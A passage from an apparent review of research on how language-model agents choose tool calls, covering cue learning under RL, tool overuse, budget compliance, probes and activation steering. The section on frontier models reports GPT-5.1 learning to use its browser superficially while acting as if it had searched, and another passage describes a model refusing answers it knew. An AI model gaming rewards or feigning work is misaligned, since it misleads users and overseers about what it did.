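Lv and colleagues then tried to fix SFT by altering 30% of the training examples, a method they call perturbation-augmented fine-tuning. In some of these examples, they reworded tool names and documentation. In others, a tool returned an unexpected message, such as an instruction to use a different tool, and the transcript showed the right response. In a third group, the task had become impossible and the right response was to say so.

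In the ticket-price version of the forbidden-name test, the model lost 50.4% of its original accuracy after ordinary SFT, but only 4.1% with the altered examples. Rewording names and documentation helped most. On its own, it reduced the loss to 14.9%, compared with 30.1% for unexpected messages and 38.9% for impossible tasks.

The RL copy lost about 30% in the same version of the test, so SFT on varied examples did better than RL on uniform ones. Uniform training data therefore seems to cause more of the problem than imitation does. A model that has seen a tool under several names can't rely on any one of them. It may have learned to read descriptions instead, or only to recognise synonyms. Recognising synonyms would also help in this test, because the replacement tool's name was a paraphrase of the old one (`fetch_grownup_price_using_name` for `get_adult_cost_by_name`).

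It is less clear that the method repairs reversed dependence. The researchers report that it reduced the loss in that case from 28.0% to 9.8%. But in their detailed results, the original loss is 51.8%, and 28.0% matches the loss for the move to medical registration.

### A tag that triggers searches

Yang and colleagues tested whether RL could teach a model to associate a tool with an irrelevant cue. They used GRPO to train a model on 500 factual questions, which a web search helps to answer, and 500 maths problems, for which it could run Python code. In one training run, every factual question began with the tag `[WEB_INDEX_742]`, and no maths problem did. The researchers then added the tag to maths problems and counted how often the model searched the web.

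The next table gives the results for GSM8K, a set of school maths problems that the model had not trained on.

| Training | Search rate with the tag | Search rate without it | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 0.0% | +0.1 |
| RL, no tags | 1.5% | 0.1% | +1.4 |
| RL, tag on factual questions | 40.1% | 0.9% | +39.2 |
| The same, with a penalty for unnecessary calls | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.0 |

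At the rates in the third row, a model given 1,000 of these problems would search on about 401 with the tag and 9 without it. The problems are the same, so the tag accounts for the other 392 searches. This response came from training with the tag, not from "web index" being a reasonable hint to search the web, because the models in the first two rows were given the same words and hardly ever searched.

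This habit would barely affect an outcome reward, since the model solved 83.0% of the problems with the tag and 84.4% without it. Two other cues, the tag `[REFERENCE]` and an instruction to put the answer between `<answer>` markers, also led to needless searches. Across the three cues and two sets of maths problems, the increase ranged from 7.7 to 39.2 points.

In the reverse experiment, the researchers attached programming-related cues, such as the header of a Python notebook, to the maths problems. These cues, by contrast, had little effect on how often the model ran Python on factual questions. Yang and colleagues link this to how well the model had learned each task. During training, its accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45% to 75%, while its accuracy on maths stayed between 45% and 50%.

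A plausible explanation for the difference is that GRPO consistently strengthens only calls that improve the chance of success. Searching often decided whether the model got a factual question right, so training kept strengthening the search call, always with the tag present. If running Python rarely affected success, training would not have consistently strengthened Python calls or linked them to a cue.

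The meaning of the cue also mattered. When the researchers attached the programming cues to the factual questions, which the model did learn to answer, needless searches on maths problems rose by at most 3.5 points. Attaching search-related cues to maths problems had no clear effect either. So a strong association formed only when the model had learned to use the tool well and the cue suited the tool. But only search met the first condition, so some other difference between searching and running Python could explain the result.

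The effect also depended on how consistently the cue appeared with search questions in training. When all the training questions with the `<answer>` instruction were search questions, the instruction increased searches on the harder set of maths problems by 21.7 points. The increase was 11.7 points when 80% were search questions, and zero when 70% were. Each condition had only one training run, so the exact threshold is uncertain.

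### Penalising unnecessary calls

The penalty in the last row of the table comes from a second model, GPT-5 Nano, which judged whether a competent model would need each call to answer the question. The total reward was

R = (1 if the answer is correct, otherwise 0) − 0.5 · (number of unnecessary calls).

A correct answer therefore earned 0.5 after one unnecessary search and nothing after two, the same as a wrong answer with no calls. The penalty removed nearly all the extra searches for all three cues, and the model solved at least as many maths problems as before.

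This doesn't show that the model had begun to decide for itself whether it needed a search. During training, the tag appeared only on factual questions, so the penalty never applied to a search on a tagged maths problem. It did apply to searches on untagged maths problems, and to searches for facts that a competent model would know, according to the judge. The model could have learned when a search helps, or simply never to search on maths problems, and either would produce the zeros in the table. Testing it on tagged questions of a new kind, only some of which need a search, would distinguish these two explanations.

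### Why RL resists one cue and learns another

The apparent conflict between these results comes from how the model behaved before RL. It already avoided most calls to a tool whose description forbade them, and RL did not change this, so it remained fairly resistant to the misleading name. It had no existing response to the tag, and RL taught it to rely on this misleading cue. In both experiments the cue was perfectly reliable during training, so the reward did not discourage the model from relying on it.

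The experiments also measured different parts of tool selection. Lv and colleagues mostly tested which tool the model called when it needed one, and Yang and colleagues tested whether it called a tool it didn't need. A model can read descriptions carefully when it compares tools and still start a search out of habit.

Yang and colleagues didn't train an SFT copy, so neither experiment shows that RL is more likely than SFT to teach irrelevant cues. A model trained with SFT would probably have learned the tag too, since the tag would have preceded every search in its demonstrations. Liu and colleagues' earlier finding that Qwen3-4B repeated outdated actions more often after RL is also evidence against assuming that RL removes habits. RL strengthens whatever led to reward, including reliance on any cue that was present each time.

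### Tools that were not in training

If a model has learned associations with particular tools, it should do worse with new tools, especially ones unlike those it was trained on. Researchers often haven't tested this. According to *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026), most evaluations of RL for agents use tasks and interfaces similar to those in training.

In *Teaching LLMs to Learn Tool Trialing and Execution through Environment Interaction*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested a Qwen2.5-7B model that had been trained on transcripts of correct tool use. Each of the 330 tasks required both familiar and unfamiliar tools. The model needed all of them, but it called those whose documentation most resembled that of its training tools more often than the others.

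ToolMaster trains a model to try tools out before using them. The model first imitates transcripts in which a stronger model makes test calls, observes the results and corrects its mistakes. It is then trained further with RL. After this training, it called familiar and unfamiliar tools about equally often. On ToolHop, a set of multi-step questions with tools from outside the training data, Qwen2.5-7B scored 16.7% before training, 27.4% after SFT on ordinary successful transcripts and 37.4% with ToolMaster. The stronger Qwen3-8B gained less, scoring 38.6%, 43.7% and 45.0%.

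Test calls let the model judge a tool by what it has done as well as by its metadata. However, some actions can't be undone. A trial search is harmless, but a trial of `send_email` may send Kevin a message. Gao and colleagues therefore recommend a sandbox or other safeguards for tools that change data.

In *ToolCompass*, Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause of poor transfer in the model's activations. They used AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps, and kept Amazon and Gmail out of the training tasks. After ordinary GRPO training, calls to the same app had similar activations even when they did different things. Calls that did the same thing in different apps, such as searching for products on Amazon and for songs on Spotify, had very different activations.

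Their method adds a training loss that groups calls by function. Each function, such as searching or deleting, has a reference direction μ, and the model's activations for a call give a direction z. The probability that the call belongs to function k is

P(k | z) = exp(μₖ · z / τ) / Σ exp(μⱼ · z / τ), summed over the functions,

and the loss is −log P for the correct function. The product μ · z is 1 when two directions coincide, and τ is set to 0.4. Suppose there are only two functions, and a search call scores 0.9 for searching and 0.3 for deleting. The probability of searching is then 1 / (1 + exp(−0.6 / 0.4)), or 82%, and training would raise it further. A second term pushes different functions apart.

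On tasks that needed the held-out apps, ToolCompass raised the success rate from 56.8% to 64.8% for Qwen3.5-4B and from 61.2% to 70.0% for Qwen3.5-9B. Both models wrote out reasoning before each call. ToolCompass also reduced an agent's average number of unproductive calls on these tasks from 12.8 with ordinary GRPO to 4.1, and increased the average number of useful exploratory calls from 10.5 to 12.6. Another language model judged which calls were unproductive and which were useful.

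Making fewer calls didn't by itself improve results. Agents trained with a rival method that rewards matching reference calls made the fewest calls, but their success rate with Qwen3.5-4B was 54.0%, below that of ordinary GRPO. This is a reason to be cautious about penalising unnecessary calls, because an agent may learn to use an unfamiliar tool by making trial calls that look unnecessary.

The other remedies transferred poorly to this setting. When Fang and colleagues applied ToolMaster to Qwen3.5-4B, the model's success rate on the held-out apps was 57.6%, less than a percentage point above its rate with ordinary GRPO. Adding the altered examples from perturbation-augmented fine-tuning to GRPO lowered the rate to 51.6%, but Lv and colleagues had designed that method for SFT.

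ToolCompass doesn't clearly favour either account of tool selection. A model that groups calls by function might be comparing tools by what they do, or it might be linking each type of request to a type of call. That link would still be a learned association, but general enough to work with apps the model has never used.

### From small models to frontier models

The clearest sign of a similar problem in a frontier model comes from OpenAI. Its safety report on GPT-5.4 Thinking includes a test for "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations", a behaviour OpenAI had earlier found in GPT-5.1 Thinking. In a forum post, Jayjader quotes an OpenAI explanation of what appears to be the same behaviour. According to that explanation, a bug in training had rewarded superficial use of web tools, and GPT-5.1 learned to use its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched.

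So RL can teach even a very capable model to make calls that don't serve the user's task. GPT-5.1 learned to do this because the reward itself was wrong, whereas the model in the experiment with tags picked up an accidental cue even though the reward was sound.

Accidental cues may matter less in frontier models. Lv and colleagues used the same 12 tools throughout, while Beam's RL tasks covered more than a thousand. If the threshold of roughly 80% holds elsewhere, a cue would also have to accompany one tool very consistently to matter. A random phrase is unlikely to do that in a large mixture of tasks. Formatting is more likely to, for example if most of the search questions come from one dataset with its own layout.

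Fang and colleagues also tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, without further training, on the same AppWorld tasks. GPT-5.5 succeeded on 70.2% of the tasks that didn't need Amazon or Gmail and 63.1% of those that did. Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded on 70.8% and 58.5%, respectively. Neither model had gone through the training that left out those two apps, so the tasks that need them are probably harder in themselves. If so, part of the gap for the small trained models also comes from difficulty rather than from memorised tools.

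Yang and colleagues suggest that agents may become more vulnerable to irrelevant cues as they get better at using a tool, but their evidence comes from a period when the model was still improving quickly. Under GRPO, a model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all succeed, so it should have few chances to pick up new cues once it has mastered a tool. The risk may therefore be greatest while a model is learning to use a tool, which for a frontier model would mean the tools its developer added most recently.

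## Does the choice weigh need, benefit and cost?

Before a model picks a tool, it has to choose whether to call one. To weigh that choice, it would have to estimate how well it would do alone, how much the tool would help and what the call would cost. A model that works by learned association needs none of these estimates. In the experiment with tags, an irrelevant cue was enough to trigger a search, though calls on ordinary requests may have a better basis.

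### Need, utility and affordability

Wu and colleagues turn the three estimates into quantities that researchers can measure. They give a model each question twice, once without the tool and once with a forced call, and score both answers from 0 to 1. The model needs the tool if its score without it is below an acceptable level. The utility of a call is

Δ(x) = score on x with the tool − score on x without it.

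A tool call's utility can't exceed the room for improvement, so a model that already answers perfectly gains nothing from one. Utility can also be negative. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, correctly described "Sky Blue" as a colour when it answered without searching. When it searched, it got results about football clubs and wrote about those instead, and its accuracy score fell from 1 to 0.58.

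Affordability concerns the cost of calls. As in the condition Zeng and colleagues derived for training, a call is worthwhile when its expected utility exceeds its cost, measured here on the same scale as the score. If the model can make only K calls, the best policy uses them on the K questions with the largest positive utilities.

Suppose a model has to answer three questions, with these invented scores:

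| Question | Score alone | Score with a search | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the capital of France? | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Who repaired the village clock in 1931? | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Who won yesterday's match? | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.6 |

If a search costs 0.05, the model should search for the clock and the match. If it costs 0.2, the model should search only for the match. If searches are free but the model can make only one, it should search for the match. A model that used its one search where it needed the most help would choose the clock and gain only 0.1. A model that took the questions in order and searched as soon as a search could help at all would do the same.

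Estimating utility also requires more knowledge than estimating need. A model can estimate need by assessing its own abilities and the task, but for utility it must also predict what the tool will return and whether it can use the result.

### Seven models choosing whether to search

Wu and colleagues compared these quantities with what seven models did when they were free to choose. They limited each output to 512 tokens, which left little room for reasoning. In one task, the models wrote a paragraph about each of 500 people, places and things from real chat logs, and were scored on the share of their claims that were correct.

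The fifth column below, calculated from the other columns, gives the expected score of a model that made the same share of calls but picked the items at random. For example, GPT-OSS-120B called a tool on 30% of items, so random calls would have raised its score, on average, by 30% of the difference between 0.61 and 0.76.

| Model | Never calls | Always calls | Free to choose (call rate) | Random calls at that rate | Best in hindsight |
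|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.72 (30%) | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.80 (56%) | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.82 (95%) | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.80 (92%) | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.70 (100%) | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.70 (0%) | 0.70 | 0.88 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 (32%) | 0.85 | 0.94 |

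Across 500 requests that were identical except for the name, Mistral never searched and Llama always did, so neither was deciding case by case. A fixed response to the shared wording would produce this result. On a set of real user questions, however, Mistral searched for 44% and Llama for 64%.

GPT-OSS-120B did better than random calls would have. On the real user questions, it scored 0.53 without searching, 0.45 when forced to search every time, and 0.57 when it chose for itself. It seems to have searched mostly on questions where searching helped. It could have identified these by estimating the benefit or by recognising a type of question that usually benefits.

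GPT-5.5, a model from April 2026, gained nothing from its searches, and the hindsight policy scored 0.09 higher. But that policy has access to both answers before it picks one, and Wu and colleagues describe it as an upper bound. The bound is especially loose for GPT-5.5 because they could run the model only with random sampling, so its answer to the same question varied from run to run.

Suppose a model always gets 70% of items right and has an even chance on the other 30%, whether or not it searches. It would score 0.7 + 0.3 · 0.5 = 0.85 under any policy. Keeping the better of two answers to each item would raise the score to 0.7 + 0.3 · 0.75 = 0.925, even though searching makes no difference. Much of GPT-5.5's apparent error could therefore be luck. The other six models ran without random sampling, but the hindsight policy was still based on knowledge of what the search engine would return.

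The calculator tasks distinguish between responding to a type of problem and responding to a particular problem. Across three types of problem, Mistral called the calculator more often where calling it helped more. It called on 5% of word problems with large numbers, where forced calls cut its score from 0.52 to 0.28; on 11% of multiplications with several factors, where forced calls made little difference (0.31 and 0.29); and on 56% of squares of very long numbers, where forced calls raised its score from 0 to 0.66.

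Among the 1,000 long squares, however, Mistral called the calculator on 54% of those where it helped and 59% of those where it didn't. Mistral may have learned to associate long numbers with the calculator without estimating the benefit in each case. It may also have been unable to predict which of its calls would fail.

### How much models overuse tools

Zeng and colleagues measured tool overuse in 16 models that could run Python code while solving school maths problems. Each model first attempted every problem eight times without the tool. The researchers counted a problem as simple for that model if at least half of its answers were correct, and as complex otherwise.

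| Models | Calls per simple problem | Calls per complex problem | Accuracy on simple problems, without → with tool | Accuracy on complex problems, without → with tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six frontier models | 0.53 | 0.58 | 93% → 86% | 16% → 46% |
| Four models trained with RL to use tools | 1.42 | 1.57 | 93% → 90% | 18% → 29% |
| Six other open-weight models | 0.86 | 0.93 | 96% → 81% | 14% → 16% |

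With the code tool, frontier models such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro did 30 points better on complex problems and seven points worse on simple ones. Yet on average they ran code almost equally often on both. If expected benefit had determined their calls, they should have run code much more often on the complex problems. Individual models differed somewhat. GPT-5.2 made 0.10 calls per simple problem and 0.20 per complex one, while Claude Haiku 4.5 made more calls on the simple problems.

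The changes in accuracy are probably exaggerated. Some problems count as simple because the model was lucky in its eight attempts, so its accuracy on them would fall in the next eight even if nothing had changed. The reverse holds for complex problems. Zeng and colleagues reduced the effect of luck by having some models attempt each problem 1,024 times without tools. Qwen3-8B still averaged 2.2 tool calls on problems it solved without tools more than 90% of the time, and it often made no call on problems it solved less than 20% of the time.

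Longer tasks leave more room for waste. In *CARE-PO*, Ye, Yao and colleagues (2026) examined 221 runs by Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.5-27B on GAIA, a set of research tasks with many steps. They found that 68% of all calls could have been dropped or merged with a neighbouring call, and that 83% of runs contained at least one such call. The larger model did only slightly better. Again, hindsight makes the agents look worse, since a search that finds nothing may still have been worth trying. But that doesn't excuse the calls they found that repeated an earlier one and got much the same result.

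Models also make the opposite mistake, answering from memory when they should search. *Tunable Tool-Call Rates in LLM Agents via Representation Steering* (2026) reports that steering a model towards tool use raised its accuracy on factual questions from 0.29 to 0.56, with about one search per question.

A low call rate also does not show that a model weighed the call and rejected it. *When Tools Get in the Way* (Paturi, Kenzhebayev et al., 2026) tested six models on questions they could answer from memory, and gave them a related tool that could not answer those questions. For example, a model with a weather lookup had to say which layer of the atmosphere contains most weather. GPT-OSS 20B called the tool in 2.4% of trials, the lowest rate, and Llama 3.3 70B called it in 76%, the highest.

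Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite called the tool in only 7.8% of cases, but its rate of correct answers fell from 99.4% without the tool to 23.4% with it. In one case, it declined to name an instrument it had identified correctly before, on the grounds that it could only provide weather information. It seems to have treated the tool as a limit on what it was allowed to answer. A one-sentence instruction about the tool's scope raised its rate of correct answers to 64.4%. The low call rate is therefore weak evidence of good judgement, because the model often behaved as if it could neither call the tool nor answer directly, and so had no options to weigh.

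### Telling a model that calls are expensive

When the training reward doesn't penalize tool calls, some overuse is optimal, so a model's usual call rate is weak evidence of whether it can take cost into account. To find out, researchers have to tell the model what a call costs and see which calls it stops making.

Wu and colleagues told models they had $10,000 to spend over a whole task and varied the price of a search call. When the prompt also gave the number of calls remaining, most models searched less as the price rose but still exceeded the budget. Qwen3-30B-A3B stayed closest to the budget. Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct often overspent even above $50 a call, and Llama 3.2 3B and Mistral hardly responded to the price. When the models had to work out the remaining calls themselves, none controlled its spending.

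The models also used their calls on the wrong questions, compared with an ideal policy that ranked all the questions after seeing the results. With the tightest budgets, some models occasionally found the single most valuable search, but their choices got worse as the budget grew. The comparison is unfair to the models, though, because they saw one question at a time and couldn't know whether a better use for the call would come up later.

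Overspending is harder to excuse because avoiding it requires only counting. *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports this problem in agents with differently priced tools and a fixed budget for each task. Cost feedback in the prompt did not reliably keep the agents within budget.

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, built When2Tool, a set of 18 simulated environments that vary the need for a tool in a controlled way. The environments require calculation, knowledge or following a procedure step by step, and each has three levels of difficulty. In one, for example, the easy questions include the capital of France, and the hard ones are about invented entities that no model could know. Without tools, six models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters solved 69% of easy tasks, 54% of medium ones and 16% of hard ones.

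When tools were available, the models called them often. Llama 3.3 70B made 1,482 calls on 750 easy tasks. Sun and colleagues then told the models that tools were expensive and to use them sparingly. In the 15 environments that don't require a chain of calls, average calls fell by 0.55 per easy task, 0.47 per medium task and 0.35 per hard task. Accuracy fell by 6.3, 7.9 and 11.1 percentage points, respectively.

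Sun and colleagues call this reduction indiscriminate because the models cut many calls they needed. But the models cut more calls on easy tasks than on hard ones, as we would expect if they were weighing whether each call was worth making. The instruction also didn't say how expensive a call was, so skipping calls on some hard tasks could have been reasonable.

The six models differed widely. Qwen3-32B made 0.38 fewer calls per easy task, 0.20 fewer per medium task and only about 0.08 fewer per hard task, and its accuracy barely changed, from 94.1% to 93.3%. Qwen3-14B cut its calls by about half and lost 16.3 points of accuracy. When it first had to write whether it needed a tool, it saved about as many calls and lost 8.2 points. Given the same request, both Llama models wrote that they would call a tool but then failed to produce a call in a valid format, so those results don't measure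 their judgement.

Penalising tool calls during training can make models more selective about using them. Zeng and colleagues continued RL on a Qwen2.5-7B model with a penalty of 0.05 for each call in a correct attempt. Compared with training on outcomes alone, this reduced calls from 2.2 to 0.3 per school maths problem and from 8.6 to 2.5 per problem from a 2025 competition. Accuracy was about the same on both sets, though it fell by four points on a third set. Calls fell proportionally more on the easier problems, so the model had learned to reduce them selectively rather than uniformly.

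Ye and colleagues trained three sizes of Qwen3.5 with a tag in the prompt that let the user choose "low" or "high" effort. During training, tool calls reduced the reward more under the low tag, and less on tasks that needed many calls. On GAIA, the trained models solved more tasks with fewer calls than the untrained models in five of the six combinations of model size and tag. In the sixth, the trained model matched the untrained model's success rate with 58.6% fewer calls.

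The trained models may have learned to weigh calls differently under each tag, or only to associate the low tag with short runs. Testing them with a price stated in a form that never appeared in training would help distinguish these two explanations.

### What models report and what their activations contain

A model might make poor tool calls because it can't identify when it needs help. To check this, Wu and colleagues prompted models to report whether they needed help with a question, without describing the tool. The models' answers depended on the wording of the prompt and often didn't match their tool calls. GPT-OSS-120B mostly called the tool when it had reported a need, but GPT-5.5 sometimes called it after reporting none.

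They then trained small classifiers to predict need from the activations of the six open-weight models. For most models, the classifier was more accurate than the model's own report, and the gains were largest for the smaller models. The classifiers also helped allocate limited calls. When searches were allowed on up to 40% of the items in the paragraph-writing task, using the classifier to choose which items got a search raised Gemma 3 27B's score from 0.67 to 0.71.

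On the word problems with large numbers, the same method lowered Mistral's score from 0.51 to 0.43. The classifier predicted whether Mistral needed help, and it did need help with many of these problems, but the calculator made its answers worse overall. Classifiers trained to predict utility were less reliable, even when they were also given the tool's description. Wu and colleagues explain that utility depends on what the tool will return and how well the model will use it.

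Sun and colleagues got a clearer result with When2Tool. They labelled a task as needing a tool if the model failed it without one, then trained a linear probe on the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. They measured the probe by its AUROC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen task that needs a tool above a randomly chosen one that doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. AUROC ranged from 0.89 for Qwen3-1.7B to 0.96 for Qwen3-14B.

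They then used the probe to choose the first sentence of the model's reply, either that it could solve the task directly or that it needed a tool, and the model continued from there. At one setting, this reduced calls by 0.66 per easy task and 0.24 per hard task. Overall, calls fell by 0.48 per task, or 38%, and accuracy fell by 1.7 points on average. The warning about expensive tools had reduced calls by about as much (0.46 per task) but lowered accuracy by 8.4 points.

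The average combines very different results. Accuracy fell by 9.8 points for Llama 3.1 8B and rose by 5.2 for Llama 3.3 70B. With Qwen3-4B, replacing the probe with the model's own answer to whether it could solve the task without tools gave 85.5% accuracy at 0.62 calls per task, compared with 88.5% at 0.58 for the probe.

The claim in the study's title, that agents "already know" when to call tools, goes further than these results. A probe might pick up how hard a task looks, for example from the length of the numbers, instead of the model's own limits. Sun and colleagues tested this by training a second probe only to tell easy tasks from hard ones. At a similar number of calls, it gave 82.2% accuracy, compared with 84.8% for the original. Information about the model's own failures therefore added some accuracy, but Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the original probe may still rely partly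 on surface difficulty. Surface difficulty would be a reasonable clue for a decision-maker to use.

Both kinds of classifier also had an advantage over the models' reports, because they learned from hundreds of examples of where the model had succeeded and failed. The models had no such record, and giving them one didn't necessarily help. When Sun and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on 6,000 examples that called a tool only when the model couldn't answer directly, its calls rose slightly, from 0.94 to 1.00 per task. Training on examples that avoid unnecessary calls doesn't always make a model call tools less, and a model whose activations contain information about its need for a tool doesn't necessarily act on it.

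### Bad evaluation or no evaluation

A model can fall short of the best policy and still be making decisions. Someone who overestimates the chance of rain carries an umbrella too often, but still decides whether to take it. Someone who takes an umbrella every day without considering the weather isn't making that decision, although the two may look alike in a wet month.

A high call rate can even be correct. *OverAct* (2026) treats each call as a bet between two errors. Let θ be the probability that the task needs the tool, c⁺ the cost of an unnecessary call and c⁻ the cost of omitting a necessary one. Calling has an expected cost of (1 − θ) · c⁺, and not calling has an expected cost of θ · c⁻. It is therefore best to call when

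θ > c⁺ / (c⁺ + c⁻).

If skipping a necessary tool call is nine times as bad as making an unnecessary one, the model should call the tool whenever the probability of needing it exceeds 10%. Most of its calls might then be unnecessary.

Bad evaluation can be told apart from no evaluation by checking whether the calls change when the benefit or the cost changes. Suppose three models face the earlier questions about the capital, the clock and the match. The first estimates every utility correctly, the second overestimates each by 0.3, and the third doesn't estimate anything.

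| Cost of a search | Correct estimates | Estimates 0.3 too high | No estimates, always searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Clock, match | Capital, clock, match | Capital, clock, match |
| 0.35 | Match | Clock, match | Capital, clock, match |
| 0.50 | Match | Match | Capital, clock, match |

At the lowest price, the second and third models behave identically. As the price rises, the second drops its least valuable searches first, while the third keeps making the same searches. A model that merely associates the word "expensive" with fewer calls would also search less, but there would be no reason to expect it to drop the least valuable searches first.

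Llama 3.2 3B comes closest to the third model. It called the calculator on every multiplication with several factors, and its score fell from 0.17 to 0 because it couldn't use the results. Those calls alone could reflect a very bad estimate of its ability to use the results, but it also hardly responded to the price of a search.

Qwen3-32B behaves more like the second model. It called tools too often by default, then mostly dropped calls on easy tasks when told that calls were expensive. An association between difficult-looking tasks and tools could also produce this pattern, if the warning raised the difficulty at which the model calls a tool. That would still be a crude form of evaluation, because the model would be weighing a rough estimate of need against cost.

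The 1,024 attempts provide a stricter test because they measure need by each model's own success rate, not by how hard a problem looks. Qwen3-8B's tool calls didn't follow its success rate. Zeng and colleagues conclude that the model misjudges what it knows, which assumes that it makes a judgement. If its estimates were unrelated to its ability, its calls would look like those of a model that made no estimates. Only the two models' responses to a change in the cost of a call could then distinguish them, and this experiment kept that cost fixed.

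## What inside the model sets off a tool call?

A model's activations might show whether it estimates its need for a tool in cases where its behaviour can't. Researchers can probe the activations for such an estimate, or change them and see whether the tool call changes.

### One verb, one token

Gong and colleagues looked for what makes Qwen3-8B, with reasoning off, begin a tool call. Almost any of the hundreds of tokens in an agent's prompt might matter, so they needed a small change that reliably switched the model between calling a tool and replying in text. They found one in coding requests. The model usually called its file-writing tool when asked to "write" a function in a certain file, but replied in text when asked to "discuss" the same function.

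The researchers built 500 pairs of requests that differed only in the verb, with a word such as "write", "build" or "save" in one request and "discuss", "review" or "study" in the other. They kept only pairs in which the first verb led to a tool call and the second did not, and they held out 200 pairs for testing. Someone who asks to discuss a function probably doesn't want a new file, so a change in behavior when the verb changes isn't in itself a sign of a shallow response.

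The researchers used activation patching to find where the verb has its effect. At each token of the prompt, Qwen3-8B keeps a long list of numbers, called its state, which each of the model's 36 layers updates. The final state at the last token determines the first token of the reply. Activation patching involves saving the state at one layer and position while the model processes one prompt, then pasting it into a run on another prompt. If the output changes to match that of the first prompt, the pasted state contained the information that made the outputs differ.

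Gong and colleagues pasted the model's internal states from "write" prompts into the matching "discuss" prompts. This had an effect at the verb's position in early layers and at the prompt's last position in later layers. At layer 24, pasting the state at that last position alone made the model call a tool on every held-out "discuss" prompt.

### The tool-call vector

A pasted state contains everything about the prompt up to that point, including the particular coding task. To isolate what the pairs had in common, the researchers subtracted one state from the other in each pair and averaged the results:

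μ = average of (state after an execution verb − state after an analysis verb),

taken at layer 24 and the last position, over 300 pairs. This average is the tool-call vector. Adding it started a call on every held-out analysis request, as mentioned earlier, and subtracting it from execution requests stopped every call.

These effects are also about as large as the natural difference between the two kinds of request. Before a model computes probabilities, it gives each possible token a score. The token that opens a call scored 32.28 on average after execution verbs and 25.11 after analysis verbs, a gap of 7.17. Adding the vector to analysis requests raised the score by 7.39 (103% of the gap), and subtracting it from execution requests lowered the score by 7.48 (104%).

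Any large enough disturbance might change the output, so Gong and colleagues also tried random vectors of the same length. The random vectors started calls on 18.7% of analysis requests and stopped 2.3% of calls on execution requests at layer 24.

The researchers had found the vector with one tool and one type of task. They then tried it elsewhere in the same model:

| Setting | Calls stopped by subtracting the vector | Text replies turned into calls by adding it |
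|---|---|---|
| Web search, database queries and email | 100% | 100% |
| Requests with no action verb, such as "I haven't gotten to … yet" | 93.1% | Not tested |
| Multi-turn customer service with 16 to 43 tools | 36.7% | 70.0% |

For the first row, they rescaled the vector to suit each type of task. The last row comes from τ²-Bench, a simulation in which an agent helps a telephone company's customers. The prompts contained at least 5,385 tokens of instructions and earlier conversation. Random vectors changed at most 1.5% of the outcomes, so the tool-call vector still had a specific effect. But the model still made nearly two thirds of the calls after the vector was subtracted. Subtracting it lowered the opening token's score in these conversations too, by 5.55 on average, so other influences must have kept the score high enough for a call.

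Six other open-weight models with 4 to 24 billion parameters had the same kind of vector, but its effects varied between models. In multi-turn tasks, adding it turned 92.0% of Mistral Small 3.2's text replies into tool calls, but only 7.5% of Qwen3.5-4B's. Some control results were also less clear than in Qwen3-8B. On requests without an action verb, subtracting 1.5 times the vector stopped every call by Qwen3.5-9B, but subtracting a random vector of the same length also stopped 73.8% of them.

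### A default that exists without a tool

Qwen3-8B usually opens a tool call after neutral verbs such as "handle", so it tends to call unless something in the request prevents it. To find the source of this tendency, Gong and colleagues removed parts of the scaffold and measured the probability of a call on 200 held-out tasks.

| Scaffold | Neutral verb | Analysis verb | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
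| Role instructions, tool schema and call template | 0.849 | 0.004 | 0.845 |
| Role instructions, other text as long as the schema, and call template | 0.731 | 0.155 | 0.576 |
| Role instructions and call template | 0.952 | 0.411 | 0.541 |
| Call template only | 1.000 | 0.995 | 0.005 |
| Role instructions and tool schema | Under 0.000001 | Under 0.000001 | 0.000 |

The call template shows how to write a call but doesn't describe any tool. With only the template in the prompt, the model was almost certain to make a call, even when the user had asked for a discussion. It can't have been weighing what a tool would do for the task, because the prompt described none. With the schema but no template, the model made almost no calls, although the file-writing tool was as useful as before.

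This is strong evidence that the model has learned to associate the template with the token that opens a call, but it comes from unusual prompts. If a system prompt contains only instructions for writing a call, a careful reader might also think that someone wants one, and a model without the template has not been given a format to use.

The tool schema, by contrast, makes the model respond more selectively to the request. Adding it to the role instructions and template widened the difference between the two kinds of request by about 0.30, from 0.541 to 0.845. Adding other text of the same length widened it by only 0.035, so most of the increase depends on the schema's description of the tool.

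The default also depends on the message containing a task. With the full scaffold in place, greetings, empty messages and unrelated questions produced no tool calls. A coding task without a verb produced one in 32.3% of cases.

One further experiment tests whether the verbs work as fixed triggers. Gong and colleagues combined two verbs with two tools, using 100 requests for each combination:

| Verb in the request | Share of calls with `write_file` | Share of calls with `submit_review` |
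|---|---|---|
| "Write" | 100% | 34% |
| "Review" | 4% | 100% |

The model almost never responded to "review" with a call when its only tool wrote files, but always did when the tool submitted reviews. So whether it makes a call depends on how the request relates to the available tool, which evaluated choice requires. But the second tool has "review" in its name, so word matching could also explain the result. Renaming the tool something like `post_feedback` would help rule that out. The 34% is also hard to explain as good judgement, since a tool for submitting reviews can't write a function. In those cases, the default seems to have outweighed any check of whether the tool was suitable.

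### How a request cancels the default

The difference between execution and analysis requests could arise because "write" pushes the model towards a tool call or because "discuss" pushes it away from one. In Qwen3-8B, the states for the two kinds of request separate most sharply between layers 20 and 23, so Gong and colleagues examined what those layers add.

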